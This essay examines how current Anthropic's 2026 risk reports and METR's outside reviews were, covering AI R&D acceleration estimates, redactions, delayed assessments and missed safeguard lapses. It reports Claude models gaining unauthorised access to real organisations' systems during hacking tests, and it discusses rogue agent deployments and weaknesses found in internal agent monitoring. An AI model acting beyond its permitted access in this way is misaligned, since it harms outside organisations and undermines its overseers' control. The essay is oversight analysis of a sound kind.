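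*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

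Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, and the company had a reason to favor lower values. But the public wording could describe a factor of 1.3 or 1.97, which would justify very different levels of concern.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These positions are compatible because the threshold should give an early warning, while the risk is still low.

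On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which are all relative to Anthropic's pace before the end of October 2025.

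| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
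| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

If the error in the main analysis is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a 40% chance that the true factor was 2 or more. This estimate is rough because the interval accounts for uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of models and method. METR, which also drew on private evidence, judged the chance overall to be closer to 50%, though its team wasn't unanimous.

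The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

It also matters whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed in October. If the overall factor were 2, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from other changes, such as hiring.

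Staff opinion did little to settle this. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. The large gap between 12 and 2 supports METR's complaint in May about relying on a staff survey.

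Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further than METR's formal review and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also notes that the September system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic was therefore publishing some information between Risk Reports, but a lower bound of 1.5 gave readers little warning that the estimate was near 2.

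On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. Anthropic therefore didn't concede that its August judgement had been wrong, and it remains disputed whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

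The announcement came 118 days after the August report's coverage date. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 118 days were equivalent to nearly eight months at the old rate.

The delay probably did little direct harm, since METR agreed the risk was low, but it affected whether an outside review was required. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing this threshold is one of the conditions that can make such a review compulsory. A judgement of "just below 2" left it optional, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one. METR reviewed the assessment because Anthropic chose to give it access.

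Anthropic's 2024 rule, which treated unclear results as a crossed threshold, would have worked better for an estimate of 1.97. Anthropic could now get much the same benefit by publishing a probability, such as "We think there is a 40% chance that we have crossed the threshold." This would not help competitors train a model, and readers could see the figure rise from one system card to the next.

### What the redactions hid

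Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's two November publications, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence behind METR's acceleration assessment.

A table in METR's assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which matters more for risk than whether the current factor is 1.9 or 2.1.

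Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up. This is also a serious safety argument, because an assessment of dangerously fast progress could speed it up further if it showed competitors which methods worked.

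METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR was also checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic cancelled this part of the investigation before METR reached a conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but a company that can do this could also stop a check because it was going badly.

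METR takes no payment from the companies, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures help, but such conflicts will keep arising because the field is small and evaluators and companies recruit the same people.

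The terms varied a great deal between projects:

- For the 2025 pilot, METR could read all of the redacted text, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.
- For a test of Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.
- For the October review of the misalignment section, Anthropic could veto publication altogether.
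- For the November assessment, Anthropic controlled which evidence appeared, while METR controlled the methods and conclusions.

The November terms protect METR's conclusions best. Their weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check whether the evidence supports them.

A government body could read Anthropic's full material. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company to get it. The EU's AI Office can already obtain confidential reports from developers. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but someone who doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill would have checked it.

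Redactions could also expire. A measurement of how well a training method worked in October 2026 will probably be of little use to competitors by the end of 2027. If Anthropic and METR attached a release date to each redaction, readers could eventually see how good METR's judgement had been, which would help them decide how far to trust its next report.

### Errors that faster reports would have repeated

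Some of the August changes corrected mistakes already present in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the clearest case, in which the filters meant to stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons didn't run on exchanges with contractors for eleven months. When Anthropic disclosed this in August, it also downgraded its own safety verdict from February.

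The 133 million exchanges are a measure of exposure rather than harm, since nearly all of them were presumably ordinary work. But Anthropic had listed those filters among the main protections behind its February rating, and it gave that rating without knowing they were off for a large group of users.

The latency formula assumes that an assessment is correct on its coverage date and then goes out of date, but this assessment was wrong on the day it appeared. Monthly reports would have repeated the false claim until somebody tested it. An outside review based only on the company's report, like METR's in October, could find a weak argument but would be unlikely to discover that a filter was off when the company believed it was on.

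Routinely checking the facts behind an assessment would help more than frequently rewriting it. Suppose a daily check has only a 10% chance of detecting that a safeguard is off for some group of users. If each day's result is independent, the chance of detecting the problem within 30 days is about 96%. The check should cover every group with access, because a safeguard can work for the public but be missing for contractors.

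Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, also partly because of events it had missed. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, so the new one partly reflects caution.

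According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, which had asked Anthropic for information, the earliest incident known at that point took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An incident at one company therefore prompted a check at another, which is what an incident trigger should do. Although the check began eight days after the August report's coverage date, Anthropic was right to take the results into account.

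*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

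The January incident had already happened when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic described the incident publicly on 9 September, more than seven months after it occurred. The company found it while preparing records for METR, so METR's involvement helped regardless of any analysis it did.

Some changes in the ratings are hard to follow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the automated-research rating as staying at "low" with less conviction, although the February report had called that risk "very low". A published log of ratings, with the date and reason for each change, would prevent such confusion. Verbal ratings also don't show how large a change is. Moving from "very low" to "low" could mean the estimated probability rose by half or by a factor of ten.

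### Assessing the company directly

METR also carried out its own assessments without waiting for a company to write a report first. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed.

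Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 22 days after the end of the window, so parts of the report were probably out of date before anyone outside the companies read it. Findings about how a company supervises its models should stay current longer than findings about what the models can do, because procedures usually change more slowly. METR could publish the two separately and update the capability findings more often.

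METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic was much more current. Staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it seven days later, on 5 November. Readers could then compare it with another METR document, which reviewed Anthropic's account of July. The autumn assessment described October, so it was clearly more useful to anyone who wanted to know the current risk.

METR achieved this speed by working alongside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held around 15 interviews and saw internal measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not request or receive access to try those models itself. The assessment states when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so readers can place internal models on the same timeline as public ones.

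Assuming a 40-hour week, the work took about 1,100 hours of staff time, nearly four times as much as LEAP's panelists spent on a whole survey wave. That is a lot for one company and one kind of risk, but ten people could staff all four companies in the pilot at the same level all year. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so hiring skilled people and getting access are probably bigger obstacles than money.

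Two shorter projects needed less staff time. In March, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one employee examined Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. In October, it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks. Both exercises found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny notes that the OpenAI results apply to the system as it existed up to 21 July, 93 days before publication. Such a delay can be deliberate, to give a company time to fix weaknesses before others read about them. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

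Embedded evaluators could shorten the remaining delay by publishing a brief statement every month. They would give the date of their latest evidence and say whether their overall judgement had changed. A statement of "no change" takes little time to write and reveals no secrets. Monthly statements would also make it hard for the company to hide bad news, because readers would notice a missing statement.

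### Release and assessment dates at other developers

Model evaluations allow a rough comparison between developers. METR lists its published evaluations with their dates and whether the developer took part. The table compares some of these dates with the models' launch dates.

| Model | Developer | Launch | METR's evaluation | Gap | Did the developer take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
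| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | 12 February 2025 | 48 days | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 44 days | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days | Yes |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None | Yes |

OpenAI's cooperation removed the gap between release and assessment by letting METR test the models before launch. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can study them without permission, but only from launch day. Anthropic's cooperation didn't guarantee quick assessments in early 2025, but by September 2026 METR was publishing its findings about Anthropic's models at about the time of release.

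A same-day evaluation gives readers an outside opinion quickly, but it can be shallow. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Its preliminary assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own.

Coverage is also patchy. METR's list of evaluation reports includes none on models from Google, Meta or xAI, and none on Chinese models after June 2025. For those models, outsiders depend more on the developer's own system card or on testers such as AISI and Gray Swan.

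Developers have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter version of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model.

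OpenAI's explanation was reasonable for a model that didn't advance the frontier, but it depended on the company's own judgement of what counted as frontier. Outsiders can measure how late a document is only if the developer has to publish one. Since January 2026, California's transparency law has required a report by the time of deployment, so a late or missing report can now lead to a fine.

### What a government delay would allow time for

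Governments sometimes have to act before full assessments exist. In June, the US suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and 63 days before it published the Risk Report that examines the model in detail. Officials could use the system card and whatever Anthropic told them privately, but not a finished Risk Report or METR's review of one.

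Delaying a model's release would give testers more time, and the records from 2026 suggest how much they would need. Two weeks is enough for a preliminary check like METR's of Mythos 5.1 if the developer supplies most of the evidence. A month is more realistic for a technical test with a public report, since AISI took 18 days to publish its results after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 78 days of work and another week to publish, so a similar one would fit into a 90-day delay but not a 60-day one.

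Governments couldn't sensibly require an 85-day investigation of every model. METR published evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 just 21 days apart. At that pace, three or four more models would be ready before the investigation of the first had finished. Keeping evaluators inside the company avoids this backlog, because they already know its systems when a new model arrives and can concentrate on what has changed. A delay of two to four weeks would then give them time for a meaningful check.

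A delay before public release also does not reduce risks from internal use. Anthropic's staff were relying on Model 2 while it was unreleased, and the acceleration that METR measured took place inside the company. To cover those risks, the waiting period would have to start before staff use the model widely.
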